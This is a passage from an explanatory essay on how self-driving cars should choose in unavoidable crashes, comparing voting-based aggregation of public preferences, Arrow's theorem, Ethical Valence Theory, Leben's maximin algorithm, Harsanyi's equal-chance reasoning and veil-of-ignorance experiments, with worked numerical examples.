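Drawing a voter at random, a method known as random dictatorship, gives the minority its proportional share and leaves nobody with a reason to lie. Feffer and colleagues discuss the method but do not recommend it. Economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. A single draw for all cars would give the minority a 30% chance of deciding everything, while a new draw for each crash could make two identical crashes end differently.

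Another possibility is to use the median weight for each feature instead of the mean. No one person then gains by exaggerating, but if people split into two united groups, the larger group wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues conclude that no formula will reconcile people whose values really conflict, and that voting needs to be combined with discussion. Discussion could at least uncover compromises. For example, the two groups that disagree about age might both accept a car that ignores it, but averaging would produce that car only if the two sides balanced exactly.

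Other researchers think a better formula can still help. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, note that a fixed bloc of 51% of voters can win every vote in a series. They study voting rules that divide the decisions more proportionally, so that if 30% of voters always agree with each other, they get their way in at least three decisions out of ten. To test the rules, they fitted a model to each country's Moral Machine answers and used the models' choices as votes. When countries disagreed, the results satisfied them more equally than the choices of a single worldwide model did.

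Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, get a similar result with one fixed set of weights, which is easier to publish and inspect. Their "angular mean" minimises the squared angles to the voters' lists of weights, whereas the ordinary average minimises the squared straight-line distances. Each group counts in proportion to its size. If groups of 70% and 30% are at 90° to each other, the angular mean lies 27° from the majority, and the minority wins exactly 30% of disputes.

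The angular mean gives odd results when the groups are directly opposed. To decide 30% of cases the way the opponents of favouring youth want, a fixed rule must give weight to some other feature, such as fitness. The rule would be 54° from the majority's view, with a weight of about 0.59 on youth and 0.81 on fitness. The minority would get its share only because the car would often decide by something that neither group cared about.

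Proportional methods are also designed to be fair to the people whose opinions are counted, who may not be the people in danger. If cars shared out decisions over a series of crashes, an elderly pedestrian might die because people who favored sparing the elderly had got their way in the previous few. That would be hard to justify to the pedestrian's family. The case for taking turns is much stronger in hiring, another of Chandak and colleagues' examples, because a department that loses one decision can be compensated by winning the next.

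The problem may also be smaller in practice than in theory. Baharav and colleagues found that voters in their three original datasets, including the Moral Machine's, were similar enough for every method to give them their proportional share. Large differences appeared only when the researchers selected data to increase disagreement. But some of this research, including Chandak and colleagues' work, treats whole countries as voters. *Where Should Society Draw the Line* represents 137 countries by 24 weights each. A country whose citizens are split 70 to 30 then counts as a single voter with a mild preference, and its minority is not represented separately in the vote.

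### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting has another difficulty when there are more than two options. Suppose three people rank three crash rules: minimise deaths, behave predictably and protect passengers. Anna ranks them in that order. Ben puts predictability first, then protecting passengers, then minimising deaths. Carla puts protecting passengers first, then minimising deaths, then predictability.

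| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Minimise harm | Always brake in lane | Protect passengers |
| Ben | Always brake in lane | Protect passengers | Minimise harm |
| Carla | Protect passengers | Minimise harm | Always brake in lane |

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla vote on whether a self-driving car should minimise harm, brake or protect its passengers. Anna and Carla prefer minimising harm to braking, Anna and Ben prefer braking to protecting passengers, and Ben and Carla prefer protecting passengers to minimising harm. Each rule therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern known as a Condorcet cycle. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) defines a ranking as consistent with pairwise majorities if it agrees with the majority about every pair of options, and no ranking of these three rules meets that definition.

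Whoever controls the order of voting can control the result. If the three first vote between minimising harm and braking, minimising harm wins but then loses to protecting passengers. If they first vote between braking and protecting passengers, braking wins but then loses to minimising harm. A manufacturer that wanted a self-protective rule would only have to make sure that it was voted on last.

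In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group (the Pareto condition).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
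- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half of the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With one voter from each half, x wins with 6 points to y's 5. If u and v become unavailable, y beats x by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. A car using this rule could change its choice between two manoeuvres after detecting a parked truck in the path of two other, bad ones.

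Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when a Borda count uses the average model. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extend the idea in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*. They show that many voting rules choose the same option when people's rankings come from suitable models of this kind, although the rules can disagree when rankings are unrestricted. They think this helps designers, who can justify a car's decision by citing the good properties of all those rules.

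The models avoid cycles because they give each option one average score. If minimising harm scores more than braking, and braking scores more than protecting passengers, then minimising harm must score more than protecting passengers. This escapes Arrow's theorem by using information that rankings lack, which is how far apart each voter's options are. But it requires comparing those distances between people. Suppose that Anna and Ben give their first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0 points, while Carla's weights are twice as large and give hers 4, 2 and 0. Protecting passengers wins with 5 points, against 4 for minimising harm and 3 for braking. Different majorities of two still prefer minimising harm to braking, braking to protecting passengers, and protecting passengers to minimising harm. The cycle in their preferences remains, and protecting passengers wins only because Carla's weights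 are larger.

Averaging does satisfy the Pareto condition. If every voter's model scores one outcome above another, the average model must too. Engineers could save effort by fitting a single model to everybody's answers, but they might lose this guarantee. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that a common way of fitting one model to pooled comparisons can override a preference that all the voters share. This is a good reason to model people separately, even though each separate model needs more answers than most people give.

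Cycles matter less when a car has only two options, as in the Moral Machine, because a simple majority can decide between them. But in many crashes the car has more than two options, as in Berkey's SUV case, and a society choosing a general rule has at least the three options that Anna, Ben and Carla faced.

### Ethical Valence Theory

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) combines public opinion with a separate measure of harm. In its Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim on the car not to be hurt, and that claim is stronger when the likely injury is worse. Each also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable society finds it to protect that kind of person. A "moral profile" determines how the car balances the claims of its passengers against those of other people.

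The harm to a road user in a collision is:

harm = vulnerability × change in speed

Vulnerability is 1 ÷ (1 − probability of serious injury), so it is 2 when the probability is 50% and 10 when it is 90%. The result of a manoeuvre is uncertain, so the car multiplies the harm in each possible result by that result's probability and adds up the products to get the expected harm.

Evans and colleagues give an example ranking based on surveys that found a preference for sparing young and vulnerable people. It puts young pedestrians first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. They also describe two moral profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its own passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this puts someone of higher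 valence at severe risk. A risk counts as severe when the change in speed exceeds about 25 km/h for a pedestrian or 28 km/h for a person in a frontal crash.

They tried both profiles on a simulated crash in which a car must hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's own occupants have the lowest.

| Moral profile | Car travelling at 54 km/h | Car travelling at 27 km/h |
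|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every way of sparing the pedestrian puts the altruistic car's passengers at severe risk. The car therefore switches to protecting them by hitting the pedestrian, which exposes them to an expected harm of 2.46, compared with 12.64 for hitting the wall. The egoistic car cannot protect its passengers without severe risk to someone of higher valence, so it switches to sparing the pedestrian. At the lower speed, neither collision crosses the threshold for severe risk, so the altruistic car spares the pedestrian and the egoistic car protects its passengers.

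This is a serious problem for a theory meant to reflect what the public accepts. Voters who chose "altruism" over "egoism" would probably be appalled to learn that the altruistic car runs over a child at 54 km/h while the egoistic one hits the wall. A small change in speed can also reverse whom a car protects. Evans and colleagues present these profiles only as examples, and a designer could replace the sudden switch with a gradual trade-off. But people could not meaningfully agree to a profile without seeing what it does in particular crashes.

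Evans and colleagues compare their theory to Scanlon's contract because the car responds to individuals' claims without adding them together. They acknowledge a difference, since the car does not check whether anyone could reasonably reject its principle. Its designers have to do that beforehand. The example ranking in the theory might well fail this test, because it puts a 40-year-old pedestrian below an elderly passenger protected by a metal shell and an airbag, and the pedestrian could reasonably object.

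The designers also have to decide which features affect valence, how to order them, how to measure harm and where severe risk begins. Age is especially awkward because it can count both for and against a person. An elderly person is more likely to die in a collision, which strengthens their claim, but a society that prefers to save the young may give them a lower valence. Evans and colleagues recognise that rules against discrimination may forbid any use of age, which would leave only broad categories such as cyclist and pedestrian.

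Designers who agree on how to measure harm can still disagree about what to do with the measurements. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) applies three rules to the same invented set of expected harms, and each leads to a different manoeuvre. The utilitarian rule minimises the total harm. The egalitarian rule multiplies harms by how unequal they are and selects the option with the lowest result. The Rawlsian rule starts from the most equal option and then minimises the largest harm, provided nobody ends up worse off than in that option.

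| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Total | Rule that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 | Utilitarian |
| Swerve right | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | Rawlsian |
| Brake | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | Egalitarian |

Under the egalitarian rule, the car brakes even though everyone would be safer if it swerved right. All three rules also depend on what counts as one road user. De Moura and colleagues ignore the number of people in each vehicle, so the bus in Berkey's cliffside case would count the same with 30 passengers as with one.

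### Value judgements in the procedure

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that designers who let the public decide still make moral judgements of their own, but less visibly. They distinguish three kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation combines considerations about one option, such as how many people it would save and whether they were obeying the law. Choice aggregation combines different people's rankings of the options. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possible facts and competing moral views, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

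The voting-based system involves the first two. Adding up weighted features is value aggregation, and it assumes that a large enough advantage on one feature can always outweigh a disadvantage on another. Someone who thinks a car must never swerve into a bystander, however many people this would save, cannot express that view in a list of ordinary weights. The system would record it as a large negative weight, which saving enough people could still outweigh.

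Uncertainty aggregation, which combines uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about morals, raises a different problem. Suppose a car is 70% sure that the person ahead is a child. On one moral view, saving a child is worth 2 and saving an adult is worth 1. On another, both are worth 1. If the designers consider the two views equally likely to be right, saving this person is worth 1.35, because there is a 35% chance (0.7 × 0.5) that the extra point applies. The designers can get the 70% from testing the car's cameras, but they can't get the 50% from any test. Nor can they get it from the share of the public who hold each view, because that share measures how popular the view is, not how likely it is to be right.

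Aggregating people's choices requires decisions about who has a say, how to represent their opinions and which procedure to use. The voting-based system draws on visitors to a website, represents their preferences using 23 features and combines them by averaging. Giving everyone's vote equal weight is also open to question. Baum and Slavkovik point out that a person's background can matter morally, and people who travel on foot might claim a larger say in how much risk cars may impose on pedestrians.

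Baum and Slavkovik also discuss a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, which leaves some matters to individuals whatever the majority wants. This condition suits a phone that filters images for its owner better than a self-protective setting in a car, because that setting endangers other people. For shared systems such as cars, they suggest that particular people might instead have a veto because of their role, such as representing the people affected. A pedestrians' representative could then block a rule that averaging people's preferences would have produced.

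Supporters of public voting can fairly reply that experts make value judgements too, and that a vote at least takes account of other people's. Baum and Slavkovik, who do not reject voting, want designers to state their assumptions and keep them open to challenge and revision. A society could vote on which procedure to use, but that vote would need a procedure too, so at some point a body that already has authority, such as a legislature, has to choose one. It could then publish the features, the weights and the method, along with the crashes in which a different method would have killed a different person.

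## What people would agree to without knowing who they will be

Averaging people's preferences includes those they hold because they expect to be inside the car. Behind a veil of ignorance, that expectation can't influence them, because they don't know whether they will be the passenger, the cyclist or the child on the crossing. John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both reasoned this way but reached different principles, which can require opposite choices in the same crash.

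### The original position

The parties in Rawls's original position know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, sex or talents. Davies explains in *John Rawls and the Veil of Ignorance* that the veil also hides their values and their moral and political beliefs, and that they must keep to their choices once it lifts. Because their beliefs are hidden, a committed utilitarian can't choose utilitarianism out of loyalty. No survey can fully reproduce these conditions, because respondents bring their beliefs with them.

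The parties compare principles by how they distribute primary goods, the things people want whatever else they want, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Rawls argued that the parties would use maximin, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They would accept inequality only if it made the worst-off group better off.

Rawls thought maximin suited a particular kind of decision, one in which people cannot estimate how likely they are to end up in each position, care little about gaining more than the minimum it guarantees, and would find the worst results of the alternatives intolerable. The choice between a society with slavery and one with equal liberties roughly fits this description, but it is much less clear that the choice of a crash rule does.

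### Leben's algorithm

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed that self-driving cars use maximin in crash dilemmas. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), sets out how this would work. The designers list the people affected and the actions open to the car, then use crash records to estimate each person's chance of surviving each action. The car then follows four steps:

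1. For each action, find the lowest survival chance that anyone has.
2. Choose the action whose lowest chance is highest.
3. If actions tie, set the tied figures aside and compare the next lowest.
4. If they are still tied when no figures remain, choose at random.

The last two steps are Leben's additions to Rawls.

In the worked example, four pedestrians stumble into the road from behind a parked car. A self-driving car carrying one passenger can either brake, which will not stop it in time, or swerve into a wall. The first two columns are survival chances from the blog post, and the other columns are calculated from them.

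| Action | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest chance | Average chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.238 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.794 | 1.03 |

Since 0.05 is higher than 0.01, the car brakes and probably kills all four pedestrians. Braking raises the lowest survival chance by four percentage points but causes about 2.8 more deaths on average.

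Swapping the two low figures gives a pedestrian a 0.01 chance of survival if the car brakes and the passenger a 0.05 chance if it swerves. Under maximin the car now swerves, although the expected number of deaths from each action has hardly changed. Crash records would have to be remarkably good to distinguish a 0.01 chance from a 0.05 chance for a particular person in a particular collision, so in such cases the car's choice could depend mostly on errors in the estimates.

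The car's choice can also depend on how ties are broken. Suppose the lowest figure under each action is 0.01. If the car sets aside one person's figure from each action, three pedestrians at 0.01 remain under braking, while everyone left under swerving is at 0.99, so the car swerves. But if it sets aside every 0.01 at once, only figures of 0.99 remain on either side, and it chooses at random. The blog post's instruction to "eliminate" the tied values fits the second reading better. The philosopher Geoff Keeling, who published a critique of Leben in 2018, reads the step as going person by person. Economists call that rule leximin, and it saves the larger group whenever the people who lose out would all be equally badly off.

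Leben (2019) later gave maximin a broader foundation in *Ethics for Robots*, arguing that morality evolved to make self-interested organisms cooperate and that maximin is the most effective solution to that problem. He compares finding maximin to building a bridge, because people in different cultures may arrive at the same design, and its soundness does not depend on their traditions. He is therefore wary of training machines on human judgements, because the machines would also learn people's biases, such as a preference for relatives and familiar people.

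This would mean engineers do not need to consult surveys like the Moral Machine. But a rule that works well among people who will go on cooperating is not necessarily right for five strangers in a single crash. Leben describes moral dilemmas as non-cooperative situations, and says his theory takes a solution found elsewhere and extends it to them. That extension needs a separate argument.

### Harsanyi's equal chance

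Harsanyi gave the chooser one more piece of information, an equal chance of being each person affected. A rational chooser who wants to live then picks the action with the highest average chance of survival:

average chance = (person 1's chance + person 2's chance + … + person N's chance) ÷ N

In the worked case, the averages are 0.238 for braking and 0.794 for swerving, so the car swerves. Swapping the two low figures changes the averages to 0.206 and 0.802, and the car still swerves. When only survival counts, this chooser always picks the action with the fewest expected deaths. Harsanyi's veil therefore gives a contract argument for the harm-minimising rule. Unlike the bargaining argument, it does not require road users to face equal risks in real life.

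Rawls objected that people who know nothing about their position have no grounds for treating every position as equally likely. Harsanyi thought ignoring probabilities was worse. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The worst result of taking the good job is a plane crash on the way, so someone following maximin would take the dull one, however safe flying is.

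Harsanyi's argument is stronger in a crash dilemma, because Rawls's conditions for using maximin are mostly not met there. The parties in Leben's case know that a pedestrian has a 5% chance of survival, so it seems arbitrary to stop them from using the fact that there are four pedestrians and one passenger. The minimum guaranteed by maximin is also a 95% chance of death, and anyone would care a great deal about improving on that.

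Maximin looks better in ordinary traffic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a self-driving bus with 40 passengers can move away from oncoming trucks and closer to a cyclist. This raises each passenger's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points and lowers the cyclist's by 3. The expected gain is 0.04 lives and the expected loss is 0.03, so Harsanyi's chooser moves the bus. But the cyclist's risk rises by 30 times as much as each passenger's falls. Rawls thought that this kind of sum treats separate people as if they were parts of one person, and the cyclist might understandably object for the same reason.

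### Keeling's objections and Leben's replies

Keeling doubts that Leben's algorithm is Rawlsian. Survival is plausibly a primary good, since people want it whatever else they want, but a chance of survival is not obviously one. Leben has the parties choose between different chances of survival, whereas Rawls has them choose between shares of goods. This objection weakens Leben's claim to be following Rawls more than it weakens the algorithm, which could be right even if Rawls would have rejected it.

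Keeling's other, deeper objection is that maximin conflicts with the Archimedean property, one of the standard axioms of rational choice. According to this axiom, someone who prefers C to B and B to A would give up a guaranteed B for a gamble between C and A, provided the chance of A was small enough. People accept such gambles whenever they cross a road to buy something they could do without.

Leben's case violates the axiom if there are more pedestrians. With 999 pedestrians, someone behind the veil has one chance in a thousand of being the passenger. Swerving would almost certainly leave them with a 99% chance of survival, and braking would almost certainly leave them with a 5% chance. Their average chance of survival is about 98.9% if the car swerves and 5.1% if it brakes. Under maximin the car still brakes, and it would do so even with a million pedestrians in front of it.

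A defender of maximin could say that the axioms apply to one person gambling with their own life, whereas a crash rule distributes danger among different people, whose losses do not cancel out. That view is reasonable, but the veil turns a conflict between people into a single person's gamble, so anyone who thinks the two are fundamentally different should hesitate to use the veil to argue for maximin.

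Leben also anticipated the complaint that survival chances leave out how many years of life each person has left. As Philosophical Disquisitions summarises his reply, the car could instead use quality-adjusted life years, a measure from health economics. This is possible in principle, but the car would need everyone's score before the crash, perhaps from a device that each person carried. Philosophical Disquisitions warns of the social harms of such surveillance.

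Another complaint is that maximin favours the person most likely to die, so people might take fewer precautions. The reply is that crash dilemmas are rare and that seat belts and helmets help in every other kind of accident. That seems right about behaviour, but it doesn't make the rule fair. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet, maximin directs it at the careful one. Harsanyi's rule does the same because the careful rider is more likely to survive, so this unfairness is no reason to choose one veil over the other.

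One objection to maximin is that killing four people to spare one is counterintuitive. Leben replies that someone who really did not know their place in the crash might find maximin attractive, and that every moral rule has strange results if a machine follows it consistently. The second point is true but not enough to defend maximin, because some rules have strange results more often than others, or with more people dead.

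### Lotteries and lifetimes

Tobey Scharding, a business ethicist, looked for a rule that respects the smaller group without always letting the larger one die. In "Recognize Everyone's Interests" (2021), Scharding argues that killing people merely because they are outnumbered disrespects them. The algorithm Scharding defends would probably kill fewer people, but would not decide by numbers alone. A lottery that gave each group a chance of survival in proportion to its size would have this effect. In Leben's case, the car would swerve four times out of five.

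Another problem for Leben is that he lets the car choose at random only to break a tie, even though randomising would often raise the lowest survival chance. The next table combines the chance that the car swerves with the survival chances in the original case.

| Policy | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve 49% of the time | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.45 |
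| Swerve 80% of the time | 0.21 | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| Always swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

Someone who wants to maximize the lowest chance of survival should choose the 49% lottery, which makes that chance about ten times as high as braking does. Leben could object that once the software has drawn its number, somebody will again have a 1% or 5% chance of survival. But his algorithm already distributes chances of survival, and it is hard to see why a chance that comes from a collision should count when one that comes from a random number does not. A car that applied maximin this way would choose at random, with nearly even odds, in most dilemmas between two groups, and few passengers or pedestrians would find that reassuring.

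The parties can also reach the opposite answer if they are choosing a rule for a lifetime on the road rather than what to do in one crash. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, which describes experiments on rules for an AI assistant, favours choosing principles over judging individual cases, partly because the public can understand and assess a principle more easily.

Suppose everyone has a one-in-100,000 chance over a lifetime of being in Leben's crash, and is equally likely to be any of the five people in it. Each person's lifetime risk of dying this way is about 7.6 in a million if cars brake and 2.1 in a million if they swerve. Everyone is safer with swerving, including whoever is worst off, so the car should now swerve under maximin as well as under Harsanyi's approach. Suppose instead that some people are always passengers and others always pedestrians. The passengers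 die in 99% of their crashes if cars swerve, and the pedestrians die in 95% of theirs if cars brake. If both groups have equally many such crashes, the car should again brake under maximin. Rawls's veil does not settle which of these descriptions the parties should use. The second is closer to the truth in a city where some people never ride in robotaxis.

### The Munich planner

Engineers do not have to choose a single principle. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis at the Technical University of Munich that Leben helped to examine, makes maximin one consideration among several. It starts from a car driving between a truck and a cyclist, where moving sideways shifts risk from one road user to another. The software estimates the probability of a collision and the harm it would do, then compares possible paths using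 four principles:

- The Bayes principle favours a low overall risk.
- The equality principle favours similar risks for everyone.
- The maximin principle favours protecting whoever would be worst off.
- The responsibility principle takes account of who created the danger.

Each principle adds a weighted penalty to a path. The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger rejects settings that selfishly favour the car's own passengers.

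A simplified example with invented risks shows what the weights do. It leaves out responsibility, since nobody here has done anything wrong.

| Car's position | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Largest risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer the cyclist | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Nearer the truck | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

If the total has a weight of 0.8 and the other two measures have weights of 0.1 each, the position near the cyclist scores 6.7 and the one near the truck scores 7.1. The car chooses the lower score, so it stays near the cyclist. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the scores are 6.1 and 5.3, and the car moves towards the truck.

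Weighting removes much of what is objectionable in Leben's algorithm. A large enough reduction in total risk now always outweighs a four-point difference in someone's chance of survival, so that difference can no longer justify an unlimited number of deaths. But weighting also removes the guarantee that made maximin attractive to the worst-off person.

Geisslinger took the planner's weights from a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, then tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Agreement behind a veil of ignorance can be used to argue for including maximin, but the preferences of actual survey respondents, who knew who they were, determine its weight.

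### Experiments behind the veil

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven psychology experiments with 6,261 participants. Four of the experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. The dilemmas involved medicine, charity, self-driving cars and a runaway trolley. Participants first said what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, and then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma.

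*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the car experiments, which had 735 participants. A car could hit a wall and kill its passenger, or carry on and kill nine pedestrians. People in the veil group imagined a 1-in-10 chance of being the passenger and a 9-in-10 chance of being one of the pedestrians. The control group did a similar exercise with the odds reversed, which required the same arithmetic and the same change of viewpoint but was not impartial. Both groups then judged whether it was morally acceptable to program a car to minimise loss of life. The veil group's answers favoured minimising harm more than the control group's did.

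The reversed control is a good way to isolate impartiality, but people who have just imagined being the passenger nine times out of ten may become less willing to sacrifice passengers. Part of the gap between the groups could therefore come from reduced willingness in the control group. Huang and colleagues say that anchoring, in which an earlier answer pulls a later one towards it, does not explain their results across the experiments.

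An earlier conference poster, *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017), calls such findings "contrary to the Rawlsian account", which overstates the conflict in the car dilemma. Somebody is certain to die whichever way the car goes, so the lowest survival chance is zero under both options and plain maximin doesn't favor either. If the car breaks the tie person by person, as in Keeling's reading of Leben, it saves the nine, so a participant who followed Rawls could have given the same answer as one who followed Harsanyi.

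The instructions also favoured Harsanyi's approach. They supplied equal odds and, as Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Moral Decision Making*, told people to respond "from a purely self-interested perspective". Hitting the wall gave them nine chances in ten of living, so a selfish or cautious person would choose it without caring about the greater good. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results. The findings do show that people who accept this way of being impartial tend to choose to minimise deaths. But a critic of consequentialism would object to the equal odds, which the experiment assumes.

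Martin and colleagues prefer a version in which people are equally likely to be the passenger or a pedestrian. Since a selfish person has the same chance of living either way, choosing to save the larger group is better evidence of concern for others. In their research, people who considered both viewpoints this way became more favourable to harm-minimising cars and more willing to buy them, and their moral judgements and purchasing choices were no longer inconsistent. With one passenger and ten pedestrians, however, this version gives the passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together, so it tests people's generosity better than it models an impartial contract.

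None of these designs offered a separate maximin option, but *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) did. In its main scenario, a traffic-light fault has put three pedestrians in front of a self-driving car with one passenger. Participants saw only the survival chances, not the names of the rules. The last column adds up the chances in each row.

| Rule | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Expected survivors |
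|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 |
| Minimise deaths | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 2.98 |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 2.08 |

Bruno and colleagues describe the expected value of the maximin option as just below that of minimising deaths, but by their own figures it is much closer to that of protecting the passenger. Anyone who chose maximin gave up almost one life in four to avoid leaving a person with a 1% chance of survival.

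In the first study, 239 participants in Italy answered three times. First, they saw the chances without knowing which were the passenger's. The researchers treated this as Rawls's veil. Then they learned which chances went with which role but not which role was theirs, as in Harsanyi's version. Finally, they learned their own role. A smaller study with 76 participants put the stages in random order and asked about two scenarios for each veil. The table gives the share of answers that minimised deaths, then the share that followed maximin. The remaining answers protected the other side.

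| What participants knew | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival chances only | 64% / 33% | 46% / 51% |
| Everyone's role except their own | 52% / 42% | 38% / 57% |
| Own role, likely to die if the car minimised deaths | 28% / 44% | 26% / 49% |
| Own role, likely to live if the car minimised deaths | 72% / 23% | 64% / 33% |

The researchers had expected more maximin choices behind Rawls's veil than behind Harsanyi's. They found the opposite in the first study and no significant difference in the second. They suggest that seeing the roles made people want to share the risk more evenly. It seems at least as likely that hiding a few labels does not put participants in the position that either theorist described, since everyone kept their moral beliefs and knew the odds.

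Those odds were ambiguous. Participants learned that they were equally likely to be the passenger or one of the pedestrians. If they took this as one chance in four of being each person, minimising deaths gave them about a 75% chance of living. If they took it as a coin toss between the two roles, protecting the passenger gave them the best chance of living, about 66%, compared with 50% for minimising deaths and 49% for maximin. Yet only about 6% chose to protect the passenger when they could see the roles. Either hardly anyone read the odds as a coin toss, or those who did were not choosing in their own interest.

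The results fit the ventilator experiments that Huang and colleagues ran during the pandemic, in which a doctor must give the last ventilator to either a 65-year-old who arrived first or a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Older participants generally opposed favouring the young, but those who had first imagined an even chance of being either patient generally supported it. The effect appeared in a sample of 414 people and again in one of 1,276. Nobody has repeated the 2019 car experiment as faithfully, but later studies with other designs have also found that people protect themselves less when they do not know their role.

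There is good evidence that people give fewer self-serving answers behind a veil of ignorance, but only weak evidence that they then agree on which principle to adopt. In one of the Italian studies, the largest group behind the veil preferred minimising deaths, while in the other the largest group preferred maximin.

### Whether an imaginary agreement binds anyone

Suppose a self-driving car following Leben's algorithm hits a pedestrian, and the manufacturer tells her family that she would have agreed to the rule behind a veil of ignorance. Ronald Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts applies directly. She did not agree to the rule, and what she would have agreed to in conditions she was never in does not bind her. Her case is even stronger than that of Dworkin's painting owner, because he could actually have been asked.

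The best reply is that the veil of ignorance shows what reasons there are for a rule when nobody may favour it merely because it benefits people like them. Someone dividing a cake without knowing which slice they will get has reason to cut it evenly. Someone who takes a larger slice has broken no contract, but anyone watching can explain why that is unfair. Likewise, the manufacturer should give the pedestrian's family the reasons for the rule instead of claiming that the pedestrian would have agreed to it.

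If the reasons for a rule are enough to justify it, the contract is partly unnecessary. Leben might not mind, since he thinks maximin is right because it solves a problem of cooperation. But the veil still helps people notice when they are relying on their own position, which the experiments suggest they often do. It also supports half of the legitimacy claim, that a rule may be imposed on people who have reason to accept it even if they have not accepted it.

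How much a hypothetical agreement supports a rule depends on how clearly the reasons for agreeing favour that rule over others. They do not clearly favour maximin or minimising deaths, because the parties' choice depends on whether they may use probabilities, whether they may choose a lottery, and whether they are considering one crash or a whole life. The family could accept that nobody should favour their own side and still deny that the car should have braked. They would have a much weaker case for a rule that always put passengers first, because neither Rawls's reasoning nor Harsanyi's leads to that rule, and at most 6% of answers behind a veil in the Italian studies favoured the passenger's side.

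Rawls's parties must agree because the veil of ignorance removes everything that could make them reason differently. Real people keep their differences. Among people in Italy who chose a rule without knowing who they would be, roughly a third to a half chose maximin, and most of the rest wanted to minimise deaths. Whichever rule a society adopted, a large minority would have to live under one they had rejected even when they did not know whom it would protect.

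## Political agreement through public reason and traffic law

People who would choose different crash rules, even without knowing whom the rules would protect, still have to share the roads. Citizens of democracies also disagree about abortion and inheritance, yet they live under common laws on both. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) argues that the rules for self-driving cars should be settled in the same way.

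People usually answer a trolley case by choosing an action and justifying it with a moral theory. Himmelreich thinks this treats a decision for a whole society as if one person were making it. People disagree too deeply about such cases for any theory to win broad acceptance, so he looks for "a kind of compromise" instead.

In *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, Himmelreich (2020) argues that most of the political effort should go to ordinary driving, where small risks add up across a fleet. His example is left turns across oncoming traffic. A company could plan routes that avoid these turns, but trips would be longer, and someone has to decide whether the lower risk is worth it. Programming cars to copy human drivers would still raise political questions, because in studies Himmelreich cites, drivers' willingness to yield varied with pedestrians' age, race and income.

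A compromise can also be unjust. A city's voters might agree to let cars drive faster through its poorest districts. Geoff Keeling, the critic of Leben's algorithm, objected in 2020 that there is reason to reject a society's collective judgement if it favours immoral principles.

### Public reason

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, look for a position between Himmelreich's and Keeling's. They take it from Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

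1. Self-driving cars endanger people's lives and bodies, so a liberal democracy has to regulate them.
2. Rules that affect such basic rights must be justifiable to every reasonable citizen.
3. Reasonable citizens hold incompatible religions and moral philosophies, and will go on doing so.
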